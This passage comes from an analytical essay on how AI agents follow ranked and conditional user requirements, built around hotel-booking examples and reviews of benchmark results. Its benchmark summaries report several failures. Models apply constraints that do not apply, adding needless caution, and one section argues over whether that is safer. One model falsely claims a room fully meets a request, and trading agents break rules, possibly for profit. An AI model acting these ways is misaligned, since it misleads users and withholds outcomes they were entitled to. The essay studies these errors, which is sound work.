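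They reply that in some markets, options rarely differ by tiny amounts. They compare two Samsung phones, one for $479.99 with 64 GB of storage and a 48-megapixel camera, and one for $599.99 with 128 GB and 64 megapixels. A buyer who cares most about price and chooses the cheaper phone won't change their mind if the other one drops by a few dollars. This seems right for phones but less convincing for hotels near a conference venue, which may be five, six and seven minutes' walk away.

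The traveller's words "guest rating only breaks ties" rule out accepting a longer walk for a higher rating. Without them, "walking time matters most" would also fit a weighted sum with a large weight on walking, and an agent that booked the six-minute hotel wouldn't clearly be wrong. Some travellers will have a good reason to set such a strict priority, such as a bad knee or heavy luggage.

It is less clear what the traveller would count as a tie. Walking times on a map are estimates, and a single traffic light could account for a one-minute difference. Someone who says that ratings should break ties may well consider five and six minutes the same.

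### Allowing for near-ties

The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a rule for this in 1969, called the lexicographic semiorder. As Goswami and colleagues describe it, the choice depends on the more important criterion only if the options differ on it by more than some tolerance. Otherwise, the choice depends on the next criterion.

This sounds like a small change, but it can leave the agent without a best option. Suppose walking times within two minutes of each other count as ties, and there are three feasible hotels:

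| Hotel | Minutes on foot | Guest rating |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 8.0 |
| Y | 7 | 8.6 |
| Z | 9 | 9.2 |

Hotel Y beats hotel X because they tie on walking time and Y has the higher rating. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z because its walk is four minutes shorter, which is too large a difference to count as a tie. Every hotel therefore loses to another one. If the agent compares two hotels and then compares the winner with the third, the result depends on which pair it starts with. Starting with X and Y leads to Z, starting with Y and Z leads to X, and starting with X and Z leads to Y.

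Tversky found circular choices like these when people chose between gambles that differed in the chance of winning and the size of the prize. Goswami and colleagues say more recent experiments haven't conclusively supported the finding. A person who did choose this way would be hard for any agent to serve, because no option would be best.

An agent can avoid the cycle by measuring the tolerance from the shortest walk instead of between pairs. It keeps every hotel within two minutes of the closest one and takes the highest rating among them:

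| Rule | All three available | X sold out |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | X | Y |
| Two-minute tolerance between pairs | no best option | Z |
| Within two minutes of the shortest walk | Y | Z |

The last rule always gives an answer, but that answer changes from Y to Z when X sells out, even though the agent wasn't going to book X. A tester who saw this switch might wrongly conclude that the agent had no consistent rule.

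A tolerance also changes the answer to the original request. If hotels within two minutes of the shortest walk count as tied, the early landing still gives D, but the late landing now gives F, which ties with E on walking time and wins with its rating of 9.6. Many people might prefer F, but the traveller didn't mention a tolerance, and the agent has no basis for choosing one minute over five. It can book E and point out that F is two minutes further away with a much better rating, as it would for a hotel just above the price limit.

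### An early test with a confounder

The first tests of whether models respect priorities used models from 2024. *Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on 134 travel requests in which a budget conflicted with a preference. The model first planned a trip within the budget. The user then added a preference, such as eating at a certain kind of restaurant a given number of times "if possible". Each budget was below the lowest cost of satisfying the preference in full, so the faithful response was to keep to the budget and give up at least part of the preference.

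GPT-4o exceeded the budget in 59% of cases and Llama in 61.9%. The researchers conclude that the models struggle to prioritize hard constraints over low-priority preferences.

But the models often broke budgets even without a conflict. In a separate set of 120 requests whose constraints could all be satisfied, GPT-4o met the budget 52% of the time and Llama 44% when they got all the constraints at once. The requests most comparable to the conflict cases gave the budget first and another constraint, such as a room type, in the second turn. The models broke the budget in 53% and 55% of these. Weak planning therefore explains most of the failures, since the conflict added only six or seven percentage points, and some of that may be because the conflict cases had tighter budgets.

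The order of the messages also affected how often the models met the budget. GPT-4o met it in 63% of cases when it was the last constraint the user added, compared with 47% when another constraint came last. For Llama, the figures were 67% and 45%. The models met constraints on single items, such as the room type, about equally often in either position. In the conflict cases the wish always came after the budget, so the models may have overlooked the budget while revising the plan, without ever weighing the wish against it. Both models are now far behind the best, so these percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

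### Must-haves and ranked wishes

A test of priorities is easier to interpret if the model can see all the options at once and doesn't need to plan or search. *First Things First* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests models under these conditions, with more than 3,500 questions about screenshots from shopping, booking, map and ride-hailing apps. Each question has a set of must-haves and a ranked list of nice-to-haves. A language model wrote both from the screenshot and then turned them into a single conversational request, and human annotators checked the results.

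The questions are of three kinds. In some, exactly one product meets all the must-haves. In others, several do, and the model has to choose between them by going through the nice-to-haves in order. In the rest, no product qualifies and the model should say so. (Which requirement to give up in that situation is a separate question.)

The nice-to-haves are ranked lexicographically. In the paper's example, one product has features 1, 2 and 3 from the user's list and another has 1, 2, 4 and 5. The first product is the right answer because feature 3 outranks both 4 and 5. An agent that counted features, as in the wish-list tasks of Qin and colleagues, would choose the second. For yes-or-no features, weights can reproduce the ranking exactly if each weight is larger than all the lower ones combined. With weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, the first product gets 28 points and the second gets 27.

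The researchers also made the wrong answers tempting. In questions with one right answer, the other products have more of the top nice-to-haves but lack a must-have. In questions with no right answer, each must-have has at least one product that meets it, but no product meets them all. One user needed a room that sleeps four and has a king-size bed, preferably with a balcony and a partial ocean view. No room had both a king-size bed and space for four. A model recommended a room with two double beds, a balcony and a partial ocean view, and said it fully met the request.

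One model made the opposite mistake and treated a preference as a requirement. Another user wanted a room for two at up to $300 a night, preferably with a rating of at least 8.5. The model replied that no rooms were available, although several met the requirements for group size and price.

The table gives the share of correct answers. In the last column, the models received the must-haves and nice-to-haves as separate lists, so they didn't have to work out which was which.

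| Model | One product fits | Several fit | None fits | All questions | All, with separate lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.9% | 82.3% | 78.6% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5 | 85.2% | 78.1% | 80.2% | 80.9% | 82.5% |
| Doubao 1.6 Seed | 78.7% | 77.0% | 84.1% | 80.6% | 82.2% |
| o3 | 77.8% | 80.0% | 83.1% | 79.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.3% | 70.2% | 50.6% | 66.6% | 67.7% |
| Llama 4 | 55.5% | 54.5% | 36.9% | 52.0% | 55.0% |
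| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 35.8% | 35.1% | 29.6% | 34.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.0% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 21.1% | 57.7% |

Four older open models from the LLaVA family got between 20% and 26% right, or 43% to 51% with the separate lists.

The four strongest models were wrong on 18% to 20% of the questions, and the separate lists removed only about a tenth of those errors. This doesn't fit Ju and colleagues' conclusion that the main problem is failing to work out the user's priorities from ordinary language. Ranking the nice-to-haves doesn't seem to be the main problem either. When several products fit, GPT-5 did seven points worse than on questions where only one fits and no ranking is needed, but o3 did two points better. Annotators who looked at the models' mistakes also found that the models often violated must-haves but only occasionally put the nice-to-haves in the wrong order.

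The remaining errors could come from misreading the screenshots or from the questions themselves. Annotators judged that only 70% of the generated items had both a reasonable question and a correct answer. The researchers say this check greatly reduced errors in the items, but any that remained would keep even a perfect model below 100%. Small differences between models don't mean much, since Doubao's overall score ranged from 72% to 83% depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in its answers.

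The separate lists made a very large difference to the scores of two Qwen models. The researchers think the 72B model treated every preference as a requirement. But a model that did this would refuse too often, so it should do well on questions where nothing fits, and the 72B model got only 29.6% of those right. The 7B model's results are also puzzling. It scored 21.1% on the full benchmark and 39.8% on a random tenth of it, a much larger difference than chance would normally produce. The researchers may have run these models differently between tests.

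### Training a model to separate the two

Ju and colleagues also trained four open models with reinforcement learning, using 90% of the questions and keeping the rest for testing. For each question, the model gave five answers, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward had separate parts for using the right format, answering correctly, and correctly sorting the requirements into must-haves and nice-to-haves.

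Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved the most, from 39.8% to 55.8% on the test questions. Its score rose from 32.5% to 58.9% on questions where several products fit, but fell from 44.3% to 42.6% on questions where none did. The other three models gained about seven points each. The trained 7B model still did much worse than GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro without this training.

Learning to sort the requirements accounts for only part of the gain. When the researchers removed the sorting reward and retrained the 7B model, it scored 52.4%, so most of the 16-point improvement remained. Removing the reward for correct answers lowered the score more, to 48.3%. The sorting reward ignores the order of the nice-to-haves, so if the model learned to follow that order, it did so from the reward for correct answers.

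### Three levels of trading rules

The models in *First Things First* answer one question about one picture, but an agent may have to respect the same priorities for weeks. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMACE*, had five models trade cryptocurrencies and US shares with pretend money at live prices, from 13 April to 13 May 2026. The models made a new round of decisions every four hours. In one version of the experiment, they had three levels of rules:

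| Level | Kind of rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | hard limits from the system | leverage of at most 5 times; no order above 20% of the account |
| R1 | hard limits from the client | at most 15% in one asset; at least 10% in cash |
| R2 | the client's preferences | between 5% and 15% in cash; no trades below 10% of the account |

The models had to satisfy the higher level first. A portfolio with 7% in cash is within the client's preferred range but breaks an R1 rule, so the faithful range is 10% to 15%. The models could depart moderately from an R2 preference if a trade looked profitable enough. The rules therefore combine strict priority for the hard limits in R1 with a compensatory rule for the preferences in R2, which is probably closer to what many users want than strict priority at every level.

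(The labels "system" and "client" could suggest a different kind of priority, the one between speakers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IHEval*, test whether a system message overrides a user's message when the two conflict, which doesn't help to rank two criteria that come from the same person.)

Zhao and colleagues report the share of rounds in which a model met every R0 and R1 rule, without separating the two levels. They also report this share multiplied by a score for the R2 preferences, so dividing one by the other gives the R2 score:

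| Model | Rounds that met all hard rules | Score for preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.8% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.7% | 97% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.4% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 93% |
| Qwen3-Max | 61.3% | over 99% |

The two columns measure different things, so they don't show that the models reversed the priorities. A single broken hard rule fails the whole round, while the preference score is an average over six rules and leaves out rounds without trades. GPT-5.4 was outside the preferred cash range 81 times per 100 decisions and still scored 93% on preferences.

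Breaking the 15% limit on a single asset probably accounts for most of the failures of the two weakest models. GPT-5.4 broke this limit 31 times per 100 decisions and broke at least one hard rule in 32% of rounds. Qwen3-Max broke the limit 36 times per 100 decisions and at least one hard rule in 39% of rounds.

Records of individual decisions suggest that these breaches were mostly arithmetic mistakes. On 5 May, GPT-5.4 noted that it had about 13.66% of its account in the cryptocurrency SOL and wrote that adding $600 would keep it below the 15% limit. The account held a little over $10,000, so the order would take SOL to 19.44%. Two hours later, another order for $900 took it to 28.04%. Qwen3-Max often treated 15% as a target and bought right up to it, so a small rise in price was enough to break the limit.

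In one case, DeepSeek V3.2 clearly got the priorities right. On 1 May, it held 9.92% in cash and 15.06% in the cryptocurrency ETH, narrowly breaking two R1 rules. It sold $60 of ETH, which fixed both. The trade was far smaller than the client preferred, but the hard rules come first, and the preference has an exception for trades that restore compliance with them.

Zhao and colleagues describe four rule-following cases in detail, and none shows a model knowingly breaking a hard rule to satisfy a preference. That is too few cases to rule out such behavior, and the models were also under pressure to make money because their instructions called profit their primary mission. Still, a low pass rate on ranked rules isn't good evidence that an agent ignores the ranking, since the agent may just be making arithmetic mistakes.

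### Newer models

The models in these tests date from 2024 to spring 2026, and stronger ones are now available. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on the related skill of discovering a hidden rule by trying out cases and seeing how well different actions do. The rule may be a weighted sum, may require all or any of several conditions, or may be lexicographic. In the lexicographic version, the agent has to find out which factors matter and in what order. The rule skips any factor close to its threshold, and the first factor clearly above or below its threshold determines the choice. This tolerance can't produce a cycle, because it applies to each case separately instead of to the difference between two options.

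The rules also change partway through without warning. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 and GPT-6 Sol 61.9. GPT-6 Sol improved to 66.6 when it could still see the earlier cases and their results, so part of its difficulty was collecting evidence. These scores combine all four kinds of rule, and they measure whether an agent can discover an unstated priority, which is much harder than following one the user has stated.

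## Requirements and preferences that depend on a condition

The price ceiling and the priority on walking time apply whatever time the traveller lands. The night-desk rule applies only after 22:00, so the agent has to work out whether the rule is in force before using it. Instructions for deployed systems often contain rules like this. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models carry out "if" rules, gives the example of sending a message to billing if it mentions a refund and to support otherwise. (The study also looks for the condition and the action inside the models, which is a different kind of evidence from their choices.)

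### Conditional constraints, exceptions and conditional preferences

A conditional constraint is a requirement that applies only when a stated condition holds. Operations research would write the night-desk rule as an inequality:

desk(x) ≥ late

Here desk(x) is 1 if hotel x has a 24-hour desk and 0 otherwise, and late is 1 if the flight lands after 22:00 and 0 otherwise. For an early landing, every hotel passes because 0 and 1 are both at least 0. For a late landing, only hotels with a 24-hour desk pass. The rule doesn't require the agent to avoid 24-hour desks when the landing is early, so B, C, E and F satisfy it in both cases.

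If the agent also books the flight, it may be able to choose whether the condition holds. It could pick a flight that lands at 18:00 and then book D, which would be faithful as long as the traveller had let it choose the flight.

An exception is a condition that switches a requirement off. Suppose the traveller says "at most $200 a night, unless I land after 22:00" and keeps the rule about the desk. The ceiling then becomes

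price(x) ≤ 200 + (M × late)

where M is so large that no hotel costs more than 200 + M. For the late landing, B is now feasible, and it's the faithful choice because it's only three minutes from the venue. An agent that overlooks the exception books E. The exception doesn't give a new limit, though, and the traveller might not accept a $900 room, so the agent should check before spending much more than $200.

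"Unless" means "if not", so anyone can rewrite an exception as a conditional constraint and the other way round. "The hotel must have a 24-hour desk unless I land by 22:00" means the same as the traveller's original rule. The wording could still affect an agent that doesn't know the landing time, because "unless" makes the night desk sound like the normal case and "if" makes it sound like the special one. The agent should look up the flight, and if it can't, E is the safe choice because it's acceptable for either landing. (Conditions that depend on what a tool returns cause further problems, which need a separate discussion.)

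A conditional preference changes which option is better without ruling any out. Suppose the traveller adds, "In the centre I'd rather have no rental car. Outside it I'd rather have one." A central hotel with a car is still acceptable, but worse than the same hotel without one. The preference reverses with location, and expressing that reversal requires a different form from the inequalities above.

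### Missing the condition and applying the rule always

An agent can get the night-desk rule wrong in two opposite ways. It can miss the condition and book D for the late landing, when nobody will be at the desk. Or it can always apply the rule and book E for the early landing, so the traveller walks four extra minutes to a place with a lower guest rating and a night desk they don't need.

| How the agent treats the rule | Lands at 18:00 | Lands at 23:30 |
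|---|---|---|
| Applies it when the condition holds | D | E |
| Never applies it | D | D |
| Always applies it | E | E |

A tester who tries only the late landing can't tell a faithful agent from one that always applies the rule. The usual success rates don't distinguish the two either, because an agent that books E for the early landing meets every requirement that applies and scores 100%.

The weighted sum from the original hotel example makes at least one of these mistakes whatever its weights are. Nothing in the formula, including the bonus for a night desk, depends on the landing time, so it gives the same hotel for both landings even though the faithful answers are different.

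### Conditional rules in agents' instructions

The main evidence on missed conditions comes from AGENTIF. Qi and colleagues took its 707 instructions from 50 agents, 40 of them on GitHub and 10 in industrial use. Some conditions depend on the input, as when a rule applies only if certain keywords appear. Others depend on the model's own answer, such as "if the output exceeds 100 words, include the keyword paper".

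Models did much worse on conditional constraints than on plain ones. The 12 strongest of the 15 models met 35–42% of the conditional constraints and 54–60% of the plain ones. The other three met 24–29% and 46–48%.

A model can fail a conditional constraint because it misjudges whether the condition holds, or because it can't do what the constraint requires. Qi and colleagues separated these two causes for four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They took the conditional constraints each model had failed, deleted the condition so that the requirement always applied, and ran the model again. If the model now succeeded, they counted the original failure as an error in checking the condition. These errors made up over 30% of the failures.

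So most of the failures weren't caused by the conditions, since the models still failed when the requirement was unconditional. But errors in checking conditions could explain nearly all of the gap between conditional and plain constraints. If 30% of o1-mini's failures on conditional constraints became successes, its success rate on them would rise from 37.5% to about 56%, close to its 59.8% on plain constraints. The same calculation brings each of the other three models within four percentage points of its rate on plain constraints.

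The 30% may be too high, because any change in wording can turn a failure into a success. Comparing it with the result of an irrelevant edit of the same length would show how often this happens.

The scores are also a bit strange, because Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, met 36.6% of the conditional constraints, slightly more than GPT-4o (35.1%) and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B (35.0%). Errors in the scoring may have hidden real differences between models. GPT-4o did all the checking that needed a language model. All the models tested date from 2024 or early 2025, so these rates are weak evidence of how often current agents miss a condition.

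AGENTIF also can't detect the opposite mistake, following a conditional constraint when its condition doesn't hold, because the scoring leaves out those cases. This could be a large omission. Qi and colleagues say that conditional constraints account for about 42.6% of real-world applications, which may mean 42.6% of all constraints. But the overall success rate averages over the types of constraint, and the published figures fit only if about a tenth of the scored constraints were conditional. If both numbers refer to constraints, most of the benchmark's conditional constraints never came into force and so weren't scored.

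Training can have the same gap. *LsrIF* (2026), a method for training models on instructions with a logical structure, leaves the inactive branches of a conditional instruction out of the reward. If a rule has an "otherwise" branch, a model that follows the wrong branch will usually fail the right one and lose reward. But a model seems to lose no reward for obeying a rule without an "otherwise" branch even when its condition is false.

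About a quarter of AGENTIF's instructions contain rules about other rules, such as those that make exceptions, add detail or set priorities. The models generally did worst on rules that required them to follow only one particular constraint. Qi and colleagues suggest that the conflict between such a rule and the original constraints may confuse the models.

### Changing only the condition

A tester can catch both mistakes by giving the model the same rule twice and changing only whether the condition holds. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) did this for models of that time in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*. Their benchmark, ComplexBench, has 1,150 instructions, 350 of which are "selection" tasks, in which a condition determines which branch of the instruction to follow. One task asks for a description of a painting, in English if the painting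 contains an animal and in Chinese if it doesn't.

The task writers put the correct branch first about 70% of the time, so a model that always followed the first branch would have done well. To prevent this, the researchers made more versions of the tasks with different conditions. For example, the painting could be the *Mona Lisa* or a picture of a galloping horse.

The benchmark checks each answer with a list of yes-or-no questions, and an answer that follows the wrong branch fails every question that depends on that choice. GPT-4 passed 88% of the questions on instructions that listed several constraints without conditions. It passed 82% on selection tasks with one level of conditions, 77% with two levels and 69% with three or more. Wen and colleagues suspect that the branches a model should ignore interfere with the one it should follow.

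They then counted a group of tasks as correct only if the model got every version right. On tasks with several levels of conditions, GPT-4 managed this for 14.9% of the groups. A low score was likely under this rule. Tasks with two levels have 4.4 questions on average, so a model that passes each question 77% of the time would get both tasks in a pair completely right only about 10% of the time if its errors were independent. The result shows that GPT-4 was unreliable on these tasks, but not how often it failed because of the condition.

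Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, ran a cleaner version of this test on newer models. They started from a viral question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most models answered "walk", even though the car has to be there to be washed. A model that answers "drive" may have taken this into account, or it may just favour driving as the safer answer. If the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, the first kind of model should switch to "walk", whereas the second would still answer "drive".

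The researchers built 100 pairs of questions that differ by a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp. In one version a practical constraint applies, and in the other it doesn't. Each question offers two options, one that respects the constraint and one that would be more convenient without it. They measured

selectivity = (rate of respecting the constraint when it applies) − (rate when it doesn't)

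A model that always tells the difference scores 1. On the hotel request, never applying the desk rule and always applying it would both score 0. These are the results for five of the ten models and for the people who checked the questions:

| | Respects the constraint when it applies | Respects it when it doesn't apply | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
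| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models applied a constraint that wasn't there more often than they missed one that was. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on questions where the constraint applied, but ranked only fourth by selectivity. It usually made the cautious choice in both versions of 19 of the 100 pairs, and there was no pair where it usually made the convenient choice in both.

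The model has to infer these constraints, so the rates may differ for rules that a user states. Someone who writes "if I land after 22:00", for example, has already told the agent what to check. The human figures are also slightly inflated, because the researchers kept only questions on which most raters agreed.

*BenchPreS* (2026) found that models applied stored user preferences in messages where they didn't belong, for example by opening a bank loan application with a joke. Mistral 7B misapplied preferences least often, in 38% of cases, but it also applied them least often where they were appropriate, in 50% of cases. It seems to have used preferences less overall, largely regardless of context.

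*Learning When Skills Work* (2026) uses a simple score that covers both mistakes to evaluate a system that infers for itself when each behaviour is useful. An instance counts as correct if the system acts when the condition holds or refrains when it doesn't.

The judge also has to account for whether the condition holds. Li, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers. When the instructions mentioned the constraint that a pair of questions was about, GPT-5.4 rejected 95 of 96 correct answers to the versions where that constraint didn't apply. When given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no errors. A judge given only the rule that "the hotel needs a 24-hour desk" might similarly reject D when the landing is early.

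### Is it safer to apply the rule anyway?

One could defend the agent that books E for both landings. Flights are sometimes late, and four more minutes of walking is a small inconvenience compared with arriving at midnight to find the hotel locked. If a locked hotel is as bad for the traveller as 100 extra minutes of walking, and we ignore the small difference in ratings, E is the better booking whenever the chance of landing after 22:00 is above 4%.

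That justifies caution when the landing time is uncertain. But a flight due at 18:00 would have to be more than four hours late to land after 22:00, and the traveller presumably knew about delays when they chose that time. If delays of that length are common on the route, the agent can say so and offer E. It shouldn't apply a rule for late landings to all landings without telling the traveller.

Applying a rule when its condition isn't met can also cause problems. A company that wants its agent to flag orders above a limit doesn't want staff to review every order. Someone who says "ask me before spending more than $500" will soon get tired of an agent that asks about every small purchase. And if the rule is an exception to a limit, always applying it isn't even cautious, because it can break the limit. With "at most $200 unless I land after 22:00", an agent that always applies the exception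 books B at $205 even for the early landing.

Telling a model to think harder about conditions doesn't reliably help. Li, Zhang and colleagues tried three such prompts on four models, and selectivity clearly improved in only one of the 12 combinations, by 0.04. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first made it apply absent constraints five percentage points more often.

### Conditions on the options themselves

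A condition can also be a test that each option has to pass. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) study decisions with such conditions in *Condesion-Bench*. In each of their 251 tasks, the model gets data and news about 15 large US companies and has to buy shares at the start of a trading day to maximize profit by the end of it. Every task has three conditions: one on which stocks the model may choose, one that depends on the data, and one on how much it may buy. The condition on the data might allow only stocks whose price has risen since the day before.

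These conditions are always in force, so the benchmark can't show whether a model applies a rule at the wrong time. What it measures is how well models can check a condition against data in the prompt. The table gives the share of tasks in which a model met each condition:

| Model | Which stocks | Data | How much to buy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 94% | 97% | 100% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 97% | 100% | 89% |
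| GPT-oss-120B | 90% | 86% | 88% | 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90% | 94% | 71% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 80% | 70% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 47% | 30% | 11% |

The best models here reason before answering, and they rarely got the data condition wrong. If a model like this books D for a late landing, it probably overlooked the rule or didn't connect it with the landing time, rather than finding 23:30 and 22:00 too hard to compare.

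Newer models weren't always better. On half of the trading days, Grok 4 met all three conditions 90% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 89%, compared with 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Hwang and colleagues also examined whether models break conditions to make more money, which would be a direct sign of collapse into one objective. When the reasoning models broke a condition, they tended to pick profitable stocks, which the researchers interpret as a trade-off between following the conditions and making a profit. This is weak evidence, because even experts can hardly predict which stock will rise most in a single day, so a profitable pick doesn't show that the model broke the condition to make money. A better test would use options whose value the model can see, such as hotels.

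### Rules for one part of an answer

A rule can also apply to only one part of what the agent produces. If a traveller asks for a report on three hotels with a summary of at most 50 words, the limit applies only to the summary. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) tests this with 600 prompts. In one, the model writes a news brief with a headline and three bullet points. The headline must contain two given words and have at most 60 characters, and each bullet point can have at most 15 words.

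Rules like these are common. Mao and Chen found 606 prompts in real applications that specified a structured format, and 68% of them had at least one part nested inside another.

The best of the seven models, GPT-5.5, met every rule in 53.7% of the prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 42.8%, and the other five got between 15% and 33%. The largest drop came with the first level of nesting:

| Model | No nesting | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
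|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% |

The checking program has to find the part of the answer that a rule applies to before it can check the rule. If it can't find that part, every rule inside it fails, whatever the text says. GPT-5.5 met most of the hardest individual rules easily, for example giving an exact number of words 97% of the time, yet it met only 65.3% of all rules across the benchmark. Many of its failures therefore probably come from the outer structure rather than from losing track of which part a rule belongs to. If the program is strict, an extra line before the data might be enough to fail the whole answer. Prompts with more nesting may also contain more rules, which would lower the share of perfect answers even if nesting itself had no effect.

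Like AGENTIF, the benchmark doesn't detect when a model applies a limit too broadly. The program checks the 60-character limit only on the headline, so a model that applied it to the whole brief would pass if it met the other rules.

### Preferences that change direction

The traveller's preference about the car needs another form, because it never makes an option unacceptable. The standard form is the conditional preference network, or CP-net, which *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) describes in detail. A CP-net consists of variables, such as the hotel's location and the rental car. The parents of a variable are the other variables that affect what the user wants for it. Each variable has a table that ranks its values for every combination of its parents' values.

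Suppose the traveller would also rather stay in the centre. The tables are:

| Variable | Parent | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Location | none | centre over outside |
| Car | location | in the centre, no car over a car; outside, a car over no car |

Each preference applies only when everything else is equal. Boutilier and colleagues quote an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He meant that a round table is better than a square one of similar height, wood and price, not that any round table is better than any square one.

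An improving flip changes one variable to a value the user prefers and leaves the others alone. The traveller's two tables allow this chain of improving flips:

outside, no car → outside, car → centre, car → centre, no car

Every step is an improvement, so the tables rank all four combinations even though the traveller stated only a few simple preferences. The traveller may not have noticed that a central hotel with an unwanted car ranks above a hotel outside the centre with a wanted one. This is because, in a CP-net, violating the preference for a parent variable is worse than violating the preference for a variable that depends on it.

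Some travellers would disagree, because driving in the centre is unpleasant. For them, the preferred location also depends on whether they have a car, so each variable is a parent of the other. Statements like these can contradict each other. Suppose someone wants no car in the centre and a car outside it, but prefers the centre if they have a car and outside if they don't. Whichever combination they get, they would prefer another, and following these preferences leads back to the first combination. Boutilier and colleagues prove that this can't happen when no chain of parents leads back to the variable it started from.

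Writing a request in this form can also reveal a contradiction in one that sounds reasonable. Suppose the traveller says "I don't mind where the hotel is, but in the centre I'd rather have no car and outside it I'd rather have one." Taken strictly, "I don't mind" means that a hotel in the centre is exactly as good as one outside it, provided the traveller has a car in both cases or in neither. The centre without a car is then better than the centre with a car, which is as good as outside with a car. Outside with a car is better than outside without one, which is as good as the centre without a car, so the centre without a car is better than itself.

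The traveller almost certainly means that the centre without a car and outside it with a car are both fine. An agent that reads the instruction this way is faithful, even though it doesn't follow the formal rule literally. One remedy Boutilier and colleagues suggest is to combine the two variables into one, so that the user ranks the combinations directly.

### Finding the best combination

Finding the best combination in a CP-net without cycles is easy. The agent gives each variable without parents its preferred value, then works down through the variables that depend on them. For the traveller, it chooses the centre and then no car. If every central hotel is full, it has to choose a hotel outside the centre, so it chooses a car. An agent that looked up the best combination once and remembered only "no car" would wrongly leave the traveller without one.

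No sum of separate scores for location and car can express this preference. Suppose there were one, f(location) + g(car choice), with higher scores for better combinations:

1. In the centre, f(centre) + g(no car) > f(centre) + g(car), so g(no car) > g(car).
2. Outside, f(outside) + g(car) > f(outside) + g(no car), so g(car) > g(no car).
3. These contradict each other, so no such f and g exist.

Making the weights more extreme helped with strict priority on a fixed list of hotels, but it can't help here because the proof holds for any weights. An agent that scores each feature separately will recommend a car everywhere, recommend one nowhere, or have no preference either way.

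A single score can still work if it includes the combination. For example, it could give two points for the centre and one point if the car choice suits the location:

| Combination | Points |
|---|---|
| Centre, no car | 3 |
| Centre, car | 2 |
| Outside, car | 1 |
| Outside, no car | 0 |

This is exactly the traveller's ranking, so using a single score doesn't by itself make an agent get the car wrong. The agent may be using a score that leaves out the interaction between location and car.

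### Why comparing two combinations can be hard

With more variables, the user's statements may not settle which of two options is better. Suppose the traveller adds a preference about parking. With a car they would rather have a hotel with a car park, and without one they would rather not pay for it. Compare these two packages:

- a central hotel, with a car and no car park
- a hotel outside the centre, with a car and a car park

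The central hotel is in the better location, but the traveller would have a car they don't want and nowhere to park it. The hotel outside goes against only the preference about location, but that preference has higher priority. No chain of improving flips leads from either package to the other. Many people would probably choose the hotel outside, but nothing the traveller said implies that they would. If these are the only two packages left, an agent could recommend either without contradicting the request, but it would do better to ask.

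To prove that one option is better than another, the agent has to find a chain of improving flips between them. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features, passing a million at 20 yes-or-no features, and a chain can change the same feature back and forth. Boutilier and colleagues treat the search as a planning problem.

Showing hotels in a sensible order is easier. An agent can always find an order that doesn't contradict the user's statements, and the computation grows only with the number of features times the square of the number of hotels. But the first hotel in this order isn't necessarily one the user prefers, so an agent that books without asking needs the harder comparison.

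### Adding importance

A CP-net also can't express that walking time matters more than guest rating. If the tables show only that shorter walks and higher ratings are better, they don't settle whether D (five minutes, 8.6) beats F (11 minutes, 9.6). Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony (2006), in *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance*, add such statements to CP-nets and call the result a TCP-net, where the T stands for trade-offs. In a TCP-net, one variable is more important than another if it has strict priority over it, with everything else equal. The traveller's "walking time matters most" then puts D above F.

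Which of two preferences matters more can also depend on a condition. In Brafman and colleagues' example, a passenger cares more about the length of the journey than the airline if they have to give a talk the next day, and more about the airline otherwise. The conference traveller might similarly say that walking time matters more than guest rating before a talk, and that guest rating matters more otherwise. If they land early, an agent following these instructions would choose hotel D before a talk and hotel F on any other day. An agent that had learned one fixed order of priorities would choose the wrong hotel in one of these cases.

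### No direct test of models

No published test seems to give language models a set of CP-net preferences and check whether their choices follow them. The closest is *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model on questions about rankings. Some of the rankings are incomplete or contain ties, so some questions have no determined answer, as with the comparison between the two packages with a car. The tasks range from looking up a single preference to combining the preferences of several people.

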